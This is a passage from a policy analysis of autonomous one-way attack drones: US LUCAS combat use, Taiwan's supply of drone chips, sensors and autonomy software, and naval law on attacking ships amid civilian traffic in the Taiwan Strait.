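US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, set up its first squadron of LUCAS drones in December 2025. It used them in the opening strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, as Simkins (2026) reports in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*. US forces fired more in the following days. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the drone "indispensable", according to TWZ's *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As Indispensable By U.S. Admiral*.

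That praise is hard to check. Officials would not tell Defense One how many LUCAS drones they had used, but the number must have been small at first, because the Pentagon's technology chief said in March that the manufacturer had produced only dozens. Officials also have not named the targets or published a hit rate, and Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at CNAS, told Task & Purpose that the drones' role in the operation was unclear. The opening strikes also included Tomahawk cruise missiles, so observers can't tell from the damage what the drones achieved.

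The United States kept using such weapons. In July, Central Command said it had attacked with one-way sea drones as well as aerial ones (Prentis, *The American Shahed*, 2026). This was a year after the collision off California, and it suggests that at least some drone boats had become reliable enough to use. Central Command's statement doesn't show how much they did without an operator. In August, the command announced a multinational task force for one-way attack drones that fly, sail or travel under water (Seapower Magazine, *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force*, 2026).

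Iran claims to have shot down a LUCAS in July and another over Bandar Abbas on 25 October. DeCamp notes in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026) that Washington had not confirmed the October loss. Two losses would mean little in any case, because the drone costs $35,000 and is meant to be expendable.

Drones of this kind had an easier task in Iran than they would have in the Taiwan Strait, because most military targets on land are fixed. Planners can load the coordinates before launch, so the drone doesn't have to choose a target. The war does show that the United States can move a simple drone from first deployment to combat within a few months, and that commanders want more of them.

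The Army is working out how its units could fire long-range one-way drones at warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026) in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that damaging one ship in a raid takes 40 drones. At $35,000 each, these would cost $1.4 million, compared with about $9 million for Harpoons to do the same. But the estimate assumes that the drones reach the fleet and find a ship, and LUCAS has not been publicly shown to do either without satellites.

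### The five-year forecast, 22 months on

The Belfer Center report, published on 3 February 2025, forecast that fully autonomous weapons for defending Taiwan were at least five years from "operational maturity and fielding", or February 2030 at the earliest. It based this on shortages of battery power and realistic training data, and on the difficulty of building software that can interpret what others on the battlefield intend. It also pointed to self-driving cars, whose developers had often promised too much too soon.

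The trials of 2025 mostly support them. Four months after the forecast, American prototypes struggled to find a target under jamming, one of the simpler abilities that level five requires. The drone boats could not reliably avoid one another. LUCAS did reach combat, but that is a weaker test than it looks, because a person can choose the drone's targets and nothing public suggests that it comes near level five.

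Other events suggest the wait may not be long. The forecast covers fielding as well as technology, and LUCAS showed that the military can field a weapon quickly when commanders want it. AI models have also improved greatly since February 2025, so software may now be less of an obstacle than the authors expected. But better models don't provide images of Chinese warships in battle or make batteries lighter. Admiral Paparo said in December 2025 that his forces were practising with Replicator's weapons "in secure spaces", so the public record could well understate what those weapons can do.

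The forecast for level five still looks reasonable, with more than three years left, but it doesn't apply to every drone that can attack a ship alone. A kill-box drone needs only to cross open water without satellites, recognise a ship and dive at it. Each of those abilities already exists in some weapon or trial, so a cheap drone that combines them could plausibly arrive well before 2030. The Army could test this fairly cheaply by firing a few dozen LUCAS drones at an old remote-controlled ship, far from shore, with GPS and the satellite link both jammed.

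## Whether Taiwan's electronics and AI firms can supply it

The United States has not publicly shown a cheap drone that can attack a ship without GPS or an operator, so Taiwan has good reason to try building one. Taiwan has an unusual advantage in electronics. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips and also make sensors, motors and other parts that drones share with phones and computers. But Kessler, whose study of the industry appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, thinks Taiwan will probably have to keep relying on Western software for its military drones.

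Building small drones in quantity is no longer the main difficulty. In 2025, analysts estimated that Taiwan made 8,000 to 10,000 a year, far below the government's goal of 180,000 by 2028. But Chang, Yang and Chao report in *Taiwan pushes for role in non-China drone supply chains* that it exported 107,433 finished drones to Europe that year and 136,010 in the first three months of 2026. The Stimson Center puts Taiwan's total drone exports for 2025 at $93 million, or less than $900 per drone, so most of these drones must be very simple. *Taiwan's Drone Industry Take Off* (2026), from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, says the exported drones are typically incomplete, so the buyers presumably install some of the electronics and software themselves.

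### The parts beyond the airframe

| Part | Made in Taiwan | Mainly imported |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | MediaTek processors; camera modules in development | most AI processors, largely American designs |
| Camera | image-processing chips | stabilised mounts, in one case from Latvia |
| Thermal sensor | PixArt and Himax are working on some | high-grade detectors, from the US and Europe |
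| Inertial sensors | no major supplier | Germany, Japan and other countries |
| Flight controller | circuit boards | main chips, for example from Europe's STMicroelectronics |
| Radio | Wi-Fi and other short-range modules | long-range and military radio technology, from the US |
| Autonomy software | NCSIST (the state weapons institute), AIDC, start-ups | US and Germany |

RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, estimates that Taiwan was 70 to 80% self-sufficient in drone components by 2023–24, but the parts it did not supply itself matter most for autonomy. *Taiwan aims to close drone supply chain gaps by 2027* (Chuang, April 2026) reports that four core technology modules still came from foreign suppliers.

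The flight controller is a small board that reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. Taiwanese companies make enough of these boards to sell them to Ukraine, according to *As China looms, Taiwan makes more drones for defense* (2026), but the chips on them are often foreign. Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, reports that soldiers inspecting Thunder Tiger training drones found partly erased "CHN" markings on the flight-control chips. The company replied that STMicroelectronics makes the chips in Europe and sends some to China for packaging, the step that seals a chip in its protective case. NCSIST also acknowledged finding Chinese-made parts in military drones it was developing, according to Liao and Wu's *Taiwan defense drone maker faces Chinese component controversy*.

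Taiwan can manage its dependence on imported flight-control chips by stockpiling them. Each chip costs perhaps $10 and weighs a few grams, so enough for 200,000 drones would cost about $2 million. Taiwan could do the same with the phone-type motion sensors in cheap drones, which come mostly from Bosch in Germany, TDK in Japan and STMicroelectronics. Aircraft-grade inertial sensors would be harder to stockpile because they are expensive and governments restrict their export.

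Thermal sensors, which a drone needs to see ships at night, are harder to obtain. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* reports that a handful of Western plants make the most sensitive infrared detectors and would take years to expand. Cheap drones can use simpler detectors, but thermal lenses often contain germanium, and the British think tank RUSI (2025) reports that Chinese export curbs on germanium are affecting supplies. The Taiwanese chip company PixArt has moved into thermal imaging, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. However, spotting a warm ship several kilometres away takes a far better sensor than spotting a person in a room, and it is unclear how close PixArt is to making one.

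Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. AmCham Taiwan's *Rushing to Localize the Drone Supply Chain* (2024) describes a Latvian gimbal, fitted by the manufacturer Taiwan UAV, that can lock onto an object 3 km away and follow it. Taiwan UAV therefore imported part of the drone's autonomy along with the mount. Taiwan News reported in about early 2025 that Taiwanese firms made gimbal parts but often had them assembled in China to save money. The lack of gimbals mostly affects reconnaissance drones, because FPV drones and the simplest one-way attack drones can use a fixed camera.

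Radios are a more serious gap. In 2024, industry insiders told DIGITIMES that modules with a range of 5 to 10 km or more and advanced encryption required specialised development. The middle layer calls for ranges of up to 40 km. The US government's International Trade Administration, in *Taiwan Defense Commercial Drones*, lists long-range radio modules, infrared cameras and flight-control software among the technologies Taiwanese companies want to license from American firms or develop with them. Satellite links may become easier to get. In July 2026, Taiwan's legislature relaxed the ownership rules that had helped keep Starlink out, though Kessler says analysts still see severe obstacles.

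### Why advanced chips do not make a drone computer

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, makes them to other companies' designs. A customer such as Nvidia owns its design and decides who may buy the finished product, so TSMC cannot make extra chips for Taiwan's army. Even MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs its own chips, licenses the processor cores in them from Arm, a British company.

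Before a chip can steer a drone, engineers also have to mount it on a board with memory, a power supply and camera connections, and write the software that lets these parts work together. The board has to survive vibration and salt spray, so it usually sits in a sealed case that traps heat. The AI chips TSMC is best known for go into data centres and can each draw 1,000 W or more, roughly as much as a loaded FPV drone uses to fly. A small drone needs a chip that can recognise ships on 10 to 25 W.

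Drone orders are too small to pay for a chip designed only for drones. Designing a chip for a process as advanced as 6 nanometres (nm) can cost around $100 million. Spread over 200,000 drones, that is $500 each, more than the price of a complete Ukrainian FPV drone with target lock. It makes more sense for a drone maker to adapt a chip that also goes into shop terminals, factory cameras and home appliances, because the design cost is then spread over millions of devices.

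The small sums involved also help explain why Taiwan's biggest technology companies have shown little interest. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Struggles to Build Drone Defense Force to Counter China* (2025) found that they were giving the drone effort little help when the military had roughly 1,000 drones. According to Taiwan News, the government expects the drone-chip projects it has chosen to subsidise to generate NT$1 billion (about $31 million) within three years, but TSMC sells that much in less than three hours.

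Orders are uncertain as well as small because of the politics of defence spending. In August 2026, the legislature passed an act authorising NT$240 billion (about $7.5 billion) for military drones, but it must approve the money again each year. The government had wanted a six-year budget. A chip project takes about two years to reach a prototype, so with annual votes a designer cannot be sure that anyone will buy the result. The first tenders could appear by the end of 2026, according to *Taiwan drone makers pursue dual-track growth on domestic defense orders* (Liao, 2026).

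### Government chip projects and their results

*無人機關鍵晶片及模組自主開發研發補助計畫*, a January 2025 briefing by Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, states that most key chips in Taiwanese drones were foreign. It offers subsidies for two products, a camera module with an AI chip and a low-cost flight-control board, and recommends not limiting the subsidies to chips made at 16 nm or finer. That was sensible, because a flight controller does not need a very advanced chip.

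Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs set demanding conditions in its official notice, *公告本部「無人機關鍵晶片及模組自主開發研發補助計畫」申請事項* (2025). The camera module had to match or beat the leading foreign products at visual tracking and obstacle avoidance, and come with tools that let other companies write software for it. These tools are important because most AI developers already know the software for Nvidia's modules and would need a reason to switch. The flight-control board had to use Taiwanese chips, run open-source software and pass test flights.

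In one of the funded projects, AzureWave Technologies and Taiwan Hope Innovations are building a camera module around an existing chip, MediaTek's Genio 720, a 6 nm processor with a section designed for neural networks. The module is meant for disaster prevention and deliveries. A module that can find flood victims in a picture could in principle also find landing craft, but the developers would have to retrain the software and test it over the sea.

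Elan Microelectronics, best known for laptop touchpads, has made the most progress in sales. 魏 (Wei), a reporter for the financial site cnyes, writes that five drone makers already use image-processing chips from an Elan subsidiary in production, and about 16 other Taiwanese drone companies are testing them. The chips improve pictures taken in glare, against the light or at night. Clearer pictures in glare could help a drone stay locked on a target over a choppy sea, but improving a picture is simpler than recognising what is in it. Wei also writes that the AI processors in Taiwanese drones' gimbal cameras and obstacle-avoidance systems are still foreign, and often the whole module is foreign too.

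Elan says it has begun mass production of a drone chip that can also detect and track targets. Central News Agency's *Thunder Tiger and ELAN Microelectronics Partner* (2026) reports that Elan signed a memorandum with Thunder Tiger in May 2026 to develop AI chips and image recognition together. The memorandum commits neither company to much, but unlike a subsidy alone, it brings together a chip designer and a drone maker whose customers need the product.

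Other companies are at an earlier stage. Himax Technologies has a subsidy for a low-power vision platform that combines image processors with infrared sensing, according to Taiwan News, and MicroIP works on image recognition. A wider programme, whose recipients include PixArt, gave NT$1.3 billion (about $42 million) to 28 chip projects. Taiwan News lists drones as only one of the programme's uses, alongside cars, robots and wearable devices.

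The ministry set its first standards for Taiwanese drone chips in late 2025 (DIGITIMES, *Taiwan sets first drone chip rules to curb reliance on foreign suppliers*). In February 2026 it added a second subsidy, for radios, flight control, payloads and power systems (Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, *無人機前瞻技術研發與國際商機加速補助計畫*, 2026). So far the programmes have produced more projects than parts in service. *Taiwan drones still rely on foreign chips despite shift away from China* (Liao and Wang, August 2026) found that foreign chips were still the norm. The first projects had up to two years to deliver a prototype, so 2027 will be a fairer time to judge them.

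### Shield AI's software on Taiwanese boats and drones

Taiwan has moved faster by putting foreign software on its own vehicles. Thunder Tiger and Shield AI signed their agreement on 13 May 2026. Installing Shield AI's Hivemind software on two SeaShark boats took roughly six weeks, and the companies demonstrated the boats on 29 July in Dapeng Bay, a sheltered lagoon in Pingtung.

Shield AI's Hivemind software split the search area between two of Thunder Tiger's uncrewed boats, according to Quwa's *Taiwan’s Thunder Tiger Demonstrates Autonomous USV Teaming With Shield AI’s Hivemind*. When one boat detected the target, a crewed vessel, it shared the position, and the other set a course to intercept. The boats then escorted the vessel out of the area without human help. In November 2025, Thunder Tiger had sailed six boats from one control station in the same bay, but a person had chosen their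 formations.

The test area covered about 2 square kilometres. If a fleet's position were known only to within 5 km, a drone boat would have to search almost 80 square kilometres, 40 times as much. The boats also used signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position, but a Chinese landing ship could switch its transmitter off. Shield AI (2026) doesn't say how well the boats would have done with radar and cameras alone, and doesn't mention jamming. It lists the open ocean and larger teams as possible next steps.

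Shield AI's work with NCSIST may matter more, because Taiwanese engineers did much of it. Under a contract that Shield AI (2026) announced in February, NCSIST received a software development kit for writing its own "AI pilots" on top of Hivemind. Shield AI also agreed to install finished versions on some of the institute's vehicles. By early August, NCSIST's engineers had put their software on three Mighty Hornet III attack drones, which took them less than three months. Shield AI (2026) reports that the drones took off, searched separate sectors, kept out of a no-fly zone and landed by themselves, staying in contact with one another throughout. The announcement does not mention finding or attacking a target.

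Shield AI also makes the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that could help find the fleet. AIDC, a partly state-owned aircraft maker, has agreed to deploy and maintain Shield AI's products in Taiwan. Shield AI did not mention any V-BAT deliveries to Taiwan in its announcements of February, July and August 2026.

### Auterion, Anduril and Kratos

Auterion, a company based in the US and Germany, is a more relevant partner for FPV drones. In June 2025, it signed a memorandum with NCSIST for software that DW, the German broadcaster, describes as battle-tested in Ukraine. RSIS reports plans to put Auterion's software on up to 25,000 Thunder Tiger FPV drones. Because the software has already flown under Russian jamming, it is a better starting point for the last 5 km than anything Taiwan could test at home.

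Anduril mostly sells Taiwan complete weapons. Taiwan announced in late 2024 that it would buy 291 Altius-600M attack drones. Its special defence budget of May 2026 added 478 reconnaissance versions and 1,554 larger Altius-700M attack drones, despite lawmakers' concerns about how Anduril's equipment had performed in Ukraine. NCSIST is also due to manufacture Anduril's Barracuda-500 cruise missile in Taiwan. That would give Taiwan a production line, but not necessarily access to the missile's guidance code.

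NCSIST and Kratos, another American company, developed the Mighty Hornet IV attack drone from an existing Kratos target drone. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. jointly developed drone completes system integration* (2026) describes the drone's progress in February. Taiwan's defence ministry had not bought any when Kessler wrote.

### Who can change the code

Drone software in Ukraine sometimes needs changing within days to cope with a new jammer. Taiwan might need equally fast changes during a landing, when its undersea cables could be cut and the engineers who know the software best could be in California.

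NCSIST can apparently change how its own AI pilots behave, for instance how drones divide up a search area. It is less clear whether it can change Hivemind, the software underneath them. The institute's president, Li Shihchiang, praised Shield AI for ensuring that NCSIST could "independently operate and employ" the software, which doesn't necessarily include rewriting it. Kessler reports that the terms on technology transfer in such partnerships are secret. Taiwan may be able to change more of Auterion's software, because it builds on PX4, an open-source autopilot that anyone may copy and modify. Not all of the company's own additions are open, however.

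If foreign support stopped, drones already in Taiwan would probably keep flying, unless their software needed to check a licence over the internet. The first problem would be adapting them. Engineers could still load new maps and routes, but they might be unable to fix a fault that Chinese jammers had exposed. The next problem would be building more, because factories might not be allowed to copy the software onto new drones. US export rules could also require Washington's approval for changes or transfers, so a willing supplier might not be allowed to help.

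Taiwan could reduce this risk at modest cost by asking each supplier to keep a complete, sealed copy of the source code on the island, for release if support ended. Taiwanese engineers would then need to practise building the software from that copy and loading it onto a drone, because source code that nobody has compiled is of little use in an emergency. Suppliers may refuse or charge heavily, in which case Taiwan would do better to have its own simpler program as a fallback, even one that could only hold a course and track a target.

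At a forum in October 2026, defence executives urged Taiwan to acquire autonomous capabilities, according to Focus Taiwan's *Defense company executives underscore autonomous capabilities at forum* (2026). The executives have an interest in selling these capabilities. Taiwan's negotiators should at least find out which parts of the code the purchase includes.

### Home-grown software

NCSIST has contracts with Shield AI, but it also has long experience of its own with weapons that find their own targets. It built the radar-homing Chien Hsiang, and its Hsiung Feng anti-ship missiles have used radar seekers since the 1980s. A missile seeker is too expensive for a cheap drone, but the institute's engineers already know how to distinguish a ship's echo from waves and decoys. The Mighty Hornet II replaces the Chien Hsiang's radar-homing sensor with a camera system for both reconnaissance and attack.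 The smaller Mighty Hornet I, with a range of 8 to 10 km, depends on a human operator.

AIDC demonstrated AIxVNAV, a home-grown navigation system, in flight in June 2026. The system works without GPS by matching camera images to three-dimensional satellite maps, according to PR Times' *AIDC Develops GPS-Independent Drone Visual Navigation System for Dual-Use* (2026). It could guide a drone from a mountain launch site to the west coast, but not across the open strait.

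Universities are working on most of the relevant functions, but with small budgets. DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that the government's science council gives seven universities a total of NT$400 million a year for defence research centres, or less than US$2 million each. Their projects include camera mounts that track drones, and other academic groups work on communications for swarms. National Cheng Kung University's simulated patrol of 20 drones is among the more advanced public results.

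The council also ran a national contest in 2026 in which student teams had to combine onboard target recognition, precise target location and navigation without satellites. Each team needed a company or research institute as a partner, according to STUST's *國家科學及技術委員會辦理2026總統盃無人機競賽「無人機關鍵技術挑戰賽」* (2026). The contest is a low-cost way to find engineers who can do all three, and finding them may help Taiwan more than any of the drones entered.

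### Testing under jamming

Limits on flight testing may hold Taiwan back more than any single component. Kessler reports that geography and regulations still restrict tests, even at the government's drone centre in Chiayi, which houses several dozen companies.

Drones are much harder to test under jamming. A 10 W jammer can block an unprotected civilian GPS receiver 90 km away with a clear line of sight, and Taiwan is about 140 km across at its widest, so a careless test could disrupt airliners and phone networks over much of the island. Chinese ships and aircraft nearby could also record the signals and learn how the drones respond.

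Engineers can do some of the testing indoors, by feeding false satellite signals into a receiver through a cable or flying a small drone inside a shielded hall. At sea, they could use a very weak jammer close to the drone, because the ratio of jamming to signal matters more than the jammer's power. None of these tests reproduces dozens of strong jammers spread across a fleet, but they would reveal simple faults like those that may have caused the crashes in Alaska.

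The economics ministry made test sites one of its four priorities for the drone industry in June 2026, according to TechNews' *經濟部推四大戰略，布局台灣無人機* (2026). On the same day, the state-backed research institute ITRI launched a body to assess drones for Green UAS, an American certificate for commercial drones that covers matters such as cybersecurity and the origin of parts. The certificate will help companies export, but a drone could pass and still crash when jammed.

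Ukraine offers harsher test conditions, and Resilience Media relays reports that Thunder Tiger drones have been field-tested there. It also says that 7 of 61 Ukrainian drone companies examined by a Taiwanese think tank buy Taiwanese parts. Those companies can quickly tell Taiwanese suppliers which radios and flight controllers fail, but Taiwan would still need regular tests at sea to learn how cameras perform in the strait.

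### What autonomy adds to the price

Ukraine did not buy Thunder Tiger's drones in large numbers because they were too expensive, according to the same report. The Stimson Center finds that avoiding Chinese parts makes Taiwanese drones more expensive, but expects the difference to shrink as production grows. Critics such as The Diplomat doubt that jam-resistant drones can be cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

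Taiwan's recent budgets give a rough idea of the prices involved.

| Drone or purchase | Approximate price each |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drone with target lock | $480 |
| Taiwanese drone exports, 2025 | less than $900 |
| Attack drones in Taiwan's June 2026 budget proposal | up to $29,000 |
| LUCAS | $35,000 |
| Taiwan's Kuai Chi drone boats | $430,000 |
| Altius drones in Taiwan's May 2026 budget | $540,000 |

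The Taiwanese budget figures are averages. The June proposal was for NT$210 billion, including about NT$18 billion for 1,320 boats, and most of the rest was for 208,200 attack drones. The Altius figure is $1.1 billion divided by 2,032 drones. It probably also covers launchers, training and support, so the drones alone should cost less. Even so, one Altius seems to cost as much as 15 LUCAS drones.

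Autonomy explains only part of these differences, since a bigger airframe and engine also cost more. A computer for recognising ships might cost $300, a thermal camera $3,000 and a radar of the kind fitted to yachts $2,000. These are rough commercial prices, and military versions could cost several times more. Together, the three would add $5,300, or about 15%, to the price of a drone that costs as much as LUCAS. The equipment is worth its cost if it raises the number of drones that find and hit a ship by more than 15%, and at night the increase would probably be much larger.

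The same equipment would make a $480 FPV drone 12 times as expensive, so the critics are right in this case. But an FPV drone with a pilot on the beach mainly needs target lock, which costs $50 to $100 in Ukraine. A Taiwanese version without Chinese parts might cost two or three times that, which would still be cheap compared with flying several more drones to get the same number of hits.

Costs rise most steeply when a buyer wants every function on every drone. An aircraft-grade inertial system alone could double the price of a LUCAS-type drone, although dead reckoning is usually enough for an 80 km flight. Taiwan can keep its drones affordable by putting expensive sensors only on the types that fly far enough to need them.

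### Which functions Taiwan could supply first

Taiwan is closest to supplying terminal guidance. Taiwanese companies already make or are developing the camera, processor and tracking software needed to lock onto a target. Auterion could provide proven software in the meantime. A Taiwanese module could plausibly be in production by 2027 if the military ordered enough, though an order for a few thousand would be of little interest to a chip company.

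Taiwanese firms could also supply simple navigation. Dead reckoning needs only sensors that Taiwan can buy cheaply and stockpile, and software that its engineers can write. Taiwanese companies such as Tron Future already build radars for detecting drones, so they should be able to build a small Doppler radar to correct for wind. Long flights, which Taiwan's own drones rarely need to make, are harder because they require imported inertial sensors, or star-sighting and magnetic systems that Taiwan has not publicly developed.

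Ship recognition depends less on factories. MediaTek's processor is probably powerful enough for a basic detector, much of the software is free to download, and Taiwan can take its own training pictures of PLA ships. There is no public evidence that anyone has combined these and tested them on uncooperative ships at sea. The Dapeng Bay test came nearest, but it used AIS. A good team could build a prototype within a year, but measuring how often it confuses a ferry with a landing ship would take many more flights, in good and bad weather.

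Swarming is the capability for which Taiwan relies most on one foreign company. Taiwan's public tests of coordination software have involved two boats and three drones, all running the company's Hivemind software. The navy nevertheless requires the winner of its drone boat contract to provide swarming, so more than a thousand boats could depend on software that Taiwan may not be able to change. For aerial drones, NCSIST could instead program preplanned routes and targets without outside help.

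## Civilian ships, blockade and the law on attacking vessels in a zone

A commander can lawfully order a drone to attack any ship in a kill box only if the commander has good reason to expect the ships there to be military. The commander would have good reason if a Chinese invasion fleet were alone in the strait, but the fleet would include civilian ferries, and China could send fishing boats along with it. In a blockade, coast guard cutters and foreign merchant ships would be in the same waters.

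### The law of naval targeting

No single treaty covers war at sea. The rules come from older treaties and custom, and lawyers usually look them up in manuals, which are not binding. An international group of lawyers and naval experts wrote the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which is now being updated. The US Naval War College published the newer Newport Manual, and the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) summarises its second edition. An article in Defense One (2023) argues that the Newport Manual is preferable because it states only existing law, whereas the San Remo Manual includes "progressive statements" and was written without uncrewed warships in mind. Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, finds that the two manuals differ on some targeting questions, but both start from the same three principles.

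The principle of distinction limits attacks to military objectives. Under the San Remo Manual, a ship is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage. Warships qualify, and so do naval auxiliaries, the other ships that the armed forces own or exclusively control. Merchant ships, which are in commercial or private service, are civilian unless their use makes them military objectives. An enemy merchant ship becomes a military objective by carrying troops, laying mines, gathering intelligence for the navy or sailing in a convoy with warships. The manual forbids methods of attack that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

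Anyone who plans or carries out an attack must take precautions to avoid hitting civilians. They must take all feasible measures to learn whether civilian ships are in the area, and must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage of the attack as a whole, and the attacker must call the attack off if the harm turns out to be excessive. Nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link, so its commander has to make these judgments before launch.

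If there is doubt, the *San Remo Manual* presumes that a ship of an exempt type, such as a small coastal fishing boat, is not helping the enemy. Its commentary allows an attacker to act if the "balance of probabilities" shows otherwise, but only after gathering and assessing information.

An order to attack any ship might therefore be defensible in a kill box with 200 warships and 20 civilian vessels, but not in one with five warships and 200 fishing boats. Even in the first box, the high share of warships would not justify the order on its own, because a civilian ship does not become a lawful target by being among warships.

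Beijing might argue that these rules don't apply because it regards Taiwan as an internal matter. USINDOPACOM's *The Use of Roll-On / Roll-Off (RORO) Ferries in Military Operations* (2023), a paper by lawyers at the US command for the region, predicts this argument and says it can be refuted. US policy applies the law of war to American forces in any armed conflict, however the conflict is legally classified.

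### Whether the rules are looser at sea

*Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era* (Kraska 2025) argues that naval law is more permissive than the law on land in three ways. It allows attacks on ships that sustain the enemy's war economy, such as oil tankers. It requires only "reasonable" precautions, not all feasible ones, because few civilians are likely to be caught up in a sea battle. And civilians near the target ship count towards proportionality, but those on board do not.

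In *Waging warfare at sea*, Zeith (2026) sets out the opposing view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, where she is a legal adviser. She rejects weaker standards at sea and reports that several states do too. She points out that busy waters make it easy to mistake civilian ships for military ones. Kraska co-wrote the Newport Manual, so it is not independent support for his view.

The dispute matters for how Taiwan equips its drones. If an attacker must take every feasible precaution, Taiwan would find it hard to justify building a $35,000 drone without a $300 ship-recognition computer that could spare fishing boats in clear weather. Under the "reasonable" standard, a commander could more easily argue that the fleet's location was enough evidence. Kraska's premise fits a battle between warships in the open Pacific better than a fight in a strait full of ferries and fishing boats.

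The San Remo Manual's proportionality rule makes no exception for civilians aboard a targeted ship. Their presence matters most when sinking the ship would bring little military advantage. Sinking a ferry carrying hundreds of soldiers would probably be proportionate even if its civilian crew were counted, but sinking a cargo ship with 25 civilian sailors and a few crates of army rations might not be.

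### Which ships are lawful targets

| Vessel | Status | What a camera or radar may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | lawful target unless it has surrendered | whether it has surrendered |
| Ferry carrying troops | lawful target | whether it holds troops or passengers |
| Maritime militia boat | lawful target while helping the navy | whom it is working for |
| Small coastal fishing boat | exempt while fishing peacefully | whether it is reporting on ships |
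| Neutral cargo ship | civilian, with narrow exceptions | its cargo, and whether it has ignored a warning |
| Hospital ship | exempt; an attack is a last resort after a warning | its markings, if the drone has only radar |
| Coastal rescue craft, lifeboats | exempt | whether people are in the water nearby |

Among the civilian ships, the law is clearest on ferries. USINDOPACOM's lawyers count 30 commercial ferries in large Chinese military exercises in 2022, none of which the armed forces had painted grey or marked to distinguish them from ordinary ferries. A ferry under exclusive military control is an auxiliary and therefore a lawful target. Any other ferry becomes a lawful target when it carries troops, and probably remains one on the empty trip back to fetch more. The lawyers suspect that China is counting on its opponents' reluctance to fire on ships that look civilian.

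A drone set to attack any ship would not hold fire in such cases, but it would also attack ordinary ferries. Ferries connect Taiwan with the Penghu islands, which have about 100,000 residents and lie inside the outer layer of Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan. Taiwan would have to keep its kill boxes well away from the islands or stop the ferries before launching the drones.

Militia boats are much harder to judge because the same boat may fish one day and work for the navy the next. The Diplomat (2020) describes many as indistinguishable from China's ordinary fishing fleet. Most work on the high seas and may be captured in wartime, but some are coastal boats, which are normally immune from capture. An enemy may attack either kind while it is assisting the Chinese military. USINDOPACOM calls the militia a reserve force of the PLA, but a boat that was only fishing wouldn't become a target just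 because it belonged to the militia.

Haddick (2022), in *Which ships will be combatants in the Taiwan Strait?*, expects that Chinese commanders may use small commercial ships and fishing boats as "clutter" to hide their most important ships. A crew that knowingly tows a radar reflector to draw weapons away from a destroyer is helping the military, so its boat is a lawful target. Fishermen whom the authorities have only ordered to sea as cover may still be civilians, but a drone might be unable to tell their boat from the one towing the reflector.

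Merchant ships can hide weapons as well as troops. War on the Rocks warns that China could conceal missiles in shipping containers. A container ship armed this way is a lawful target, but a camera would show only stacked containers.

Neutral merchant ships have more protection than Chinese ones. In most cases, an attacker must warn a neutral ship carrying military goods before firing, if circumstances permit, so that the ship can change course or unload. If the ship is breaking a blockade, the attacker may fire only after warning it, and only if it then clearly refuses to stop or resists capture. A warship can call by radio, fire a shot across the bow and send a boarding party. A one-way attack drone can do none of this, so it is a poor weapon for controlling trade.

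### How many ships use the strait

The strait is one of the world's busiest waterways in peacetime. CSIS estimated that about $2.45 trillion of goods passed through it in 2022, more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade. Bloomberg found that 48% of the world's roughly 5,400 container ships used it in the first seven months of that year. That is about 2,600 different ships, or an average of at least a dozen a day. Daily traffic must be much higher, because many container ships pass through repeatedly and the count leaves out tankers, bulk carriers and fishing boats.

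Fishing boats could easily outnumber all the other vessels. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia* puts China's fishing fleet at nearly 200,000 vessels. Asia Times reports that more than 2,000 of them deployed to the East China Sea, north of Taiwan, on 25 December 2025. Satellites detected similar large, coordinated groups twice more in 2026, according to Fox News.

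Suppose 2,000 such boats, all civilian, sailed among 200 warships. A classifier that misidentified 5% of each group would flag 190 warships and 100 fishing boats as military, so about a third of the ships it flagged would be civilian. Each flagged ship would be more likely military than not, but the drones could still attack dozens of fishing boats. The balance of probabilities is too weak a safeguard on its own, so the commander would also have to weigh the total harm.

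### Whether civilian ships would leave in time

The Belfer Center report predicts that most civilian shipping will avoid the strait as tension rises. It argues that autonomous weapons could therefore follow the law more easily there than in the Middle East, where fighters often hid among civilians.

This argument works well for large merchant ships, which can sail east of Taiwan instead. The bombardment also comes before the crossing, so any ship still sailing towards Taiwan beside Chinese destroyers hours later is probably there on purpose.

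The argument is weaker for small boats, whose owners may have no other income and may hear of the danger late. It also depends on China wanting civilian vessels to leave the strait. If Haddick is right about clutter, Beijing would instead send civilian boats in with the fleet.

The Belfer Center report also assumes that the United States would have enough warning to know whether China was planning a blockade or an invasion, but it acknowledges that a blockade could turn into an invasion with less warning. The report considers a blockade more likely than an immediate invasion, so an invasion could well start with inspection vessels, militia boats and waiting merchant ships already around Taiwan. Most of the merchant ships would presumably try to leave, but not all could do so within hours.

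War also creates new civilian traffic at sea. Zeith describes civilians fleeing in overloaded boats, sometimes from beaches that are military zones. People leaving Taiwan's west coast for Penghu or China could sail into the drones' search area.

Taiwan could check a kill box for civilians before launching, but the check would soon be out of date. A drone takes 27 minutes to reach the far edge of the outer layer and might then search for half an hour. A fishing boat at 8 knots covers about 15 km in an hour, so to be sure that a box 20 km on each side stayed clear, Taiwan would have to check a square of about 50 km on each side, more than six times the area. A drone boat that takes an hour and a half to arrive would need a wider margin, and for one that waits at sea all day, a check before launch would be unreliable.

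### Surrender, wrecks and rescue

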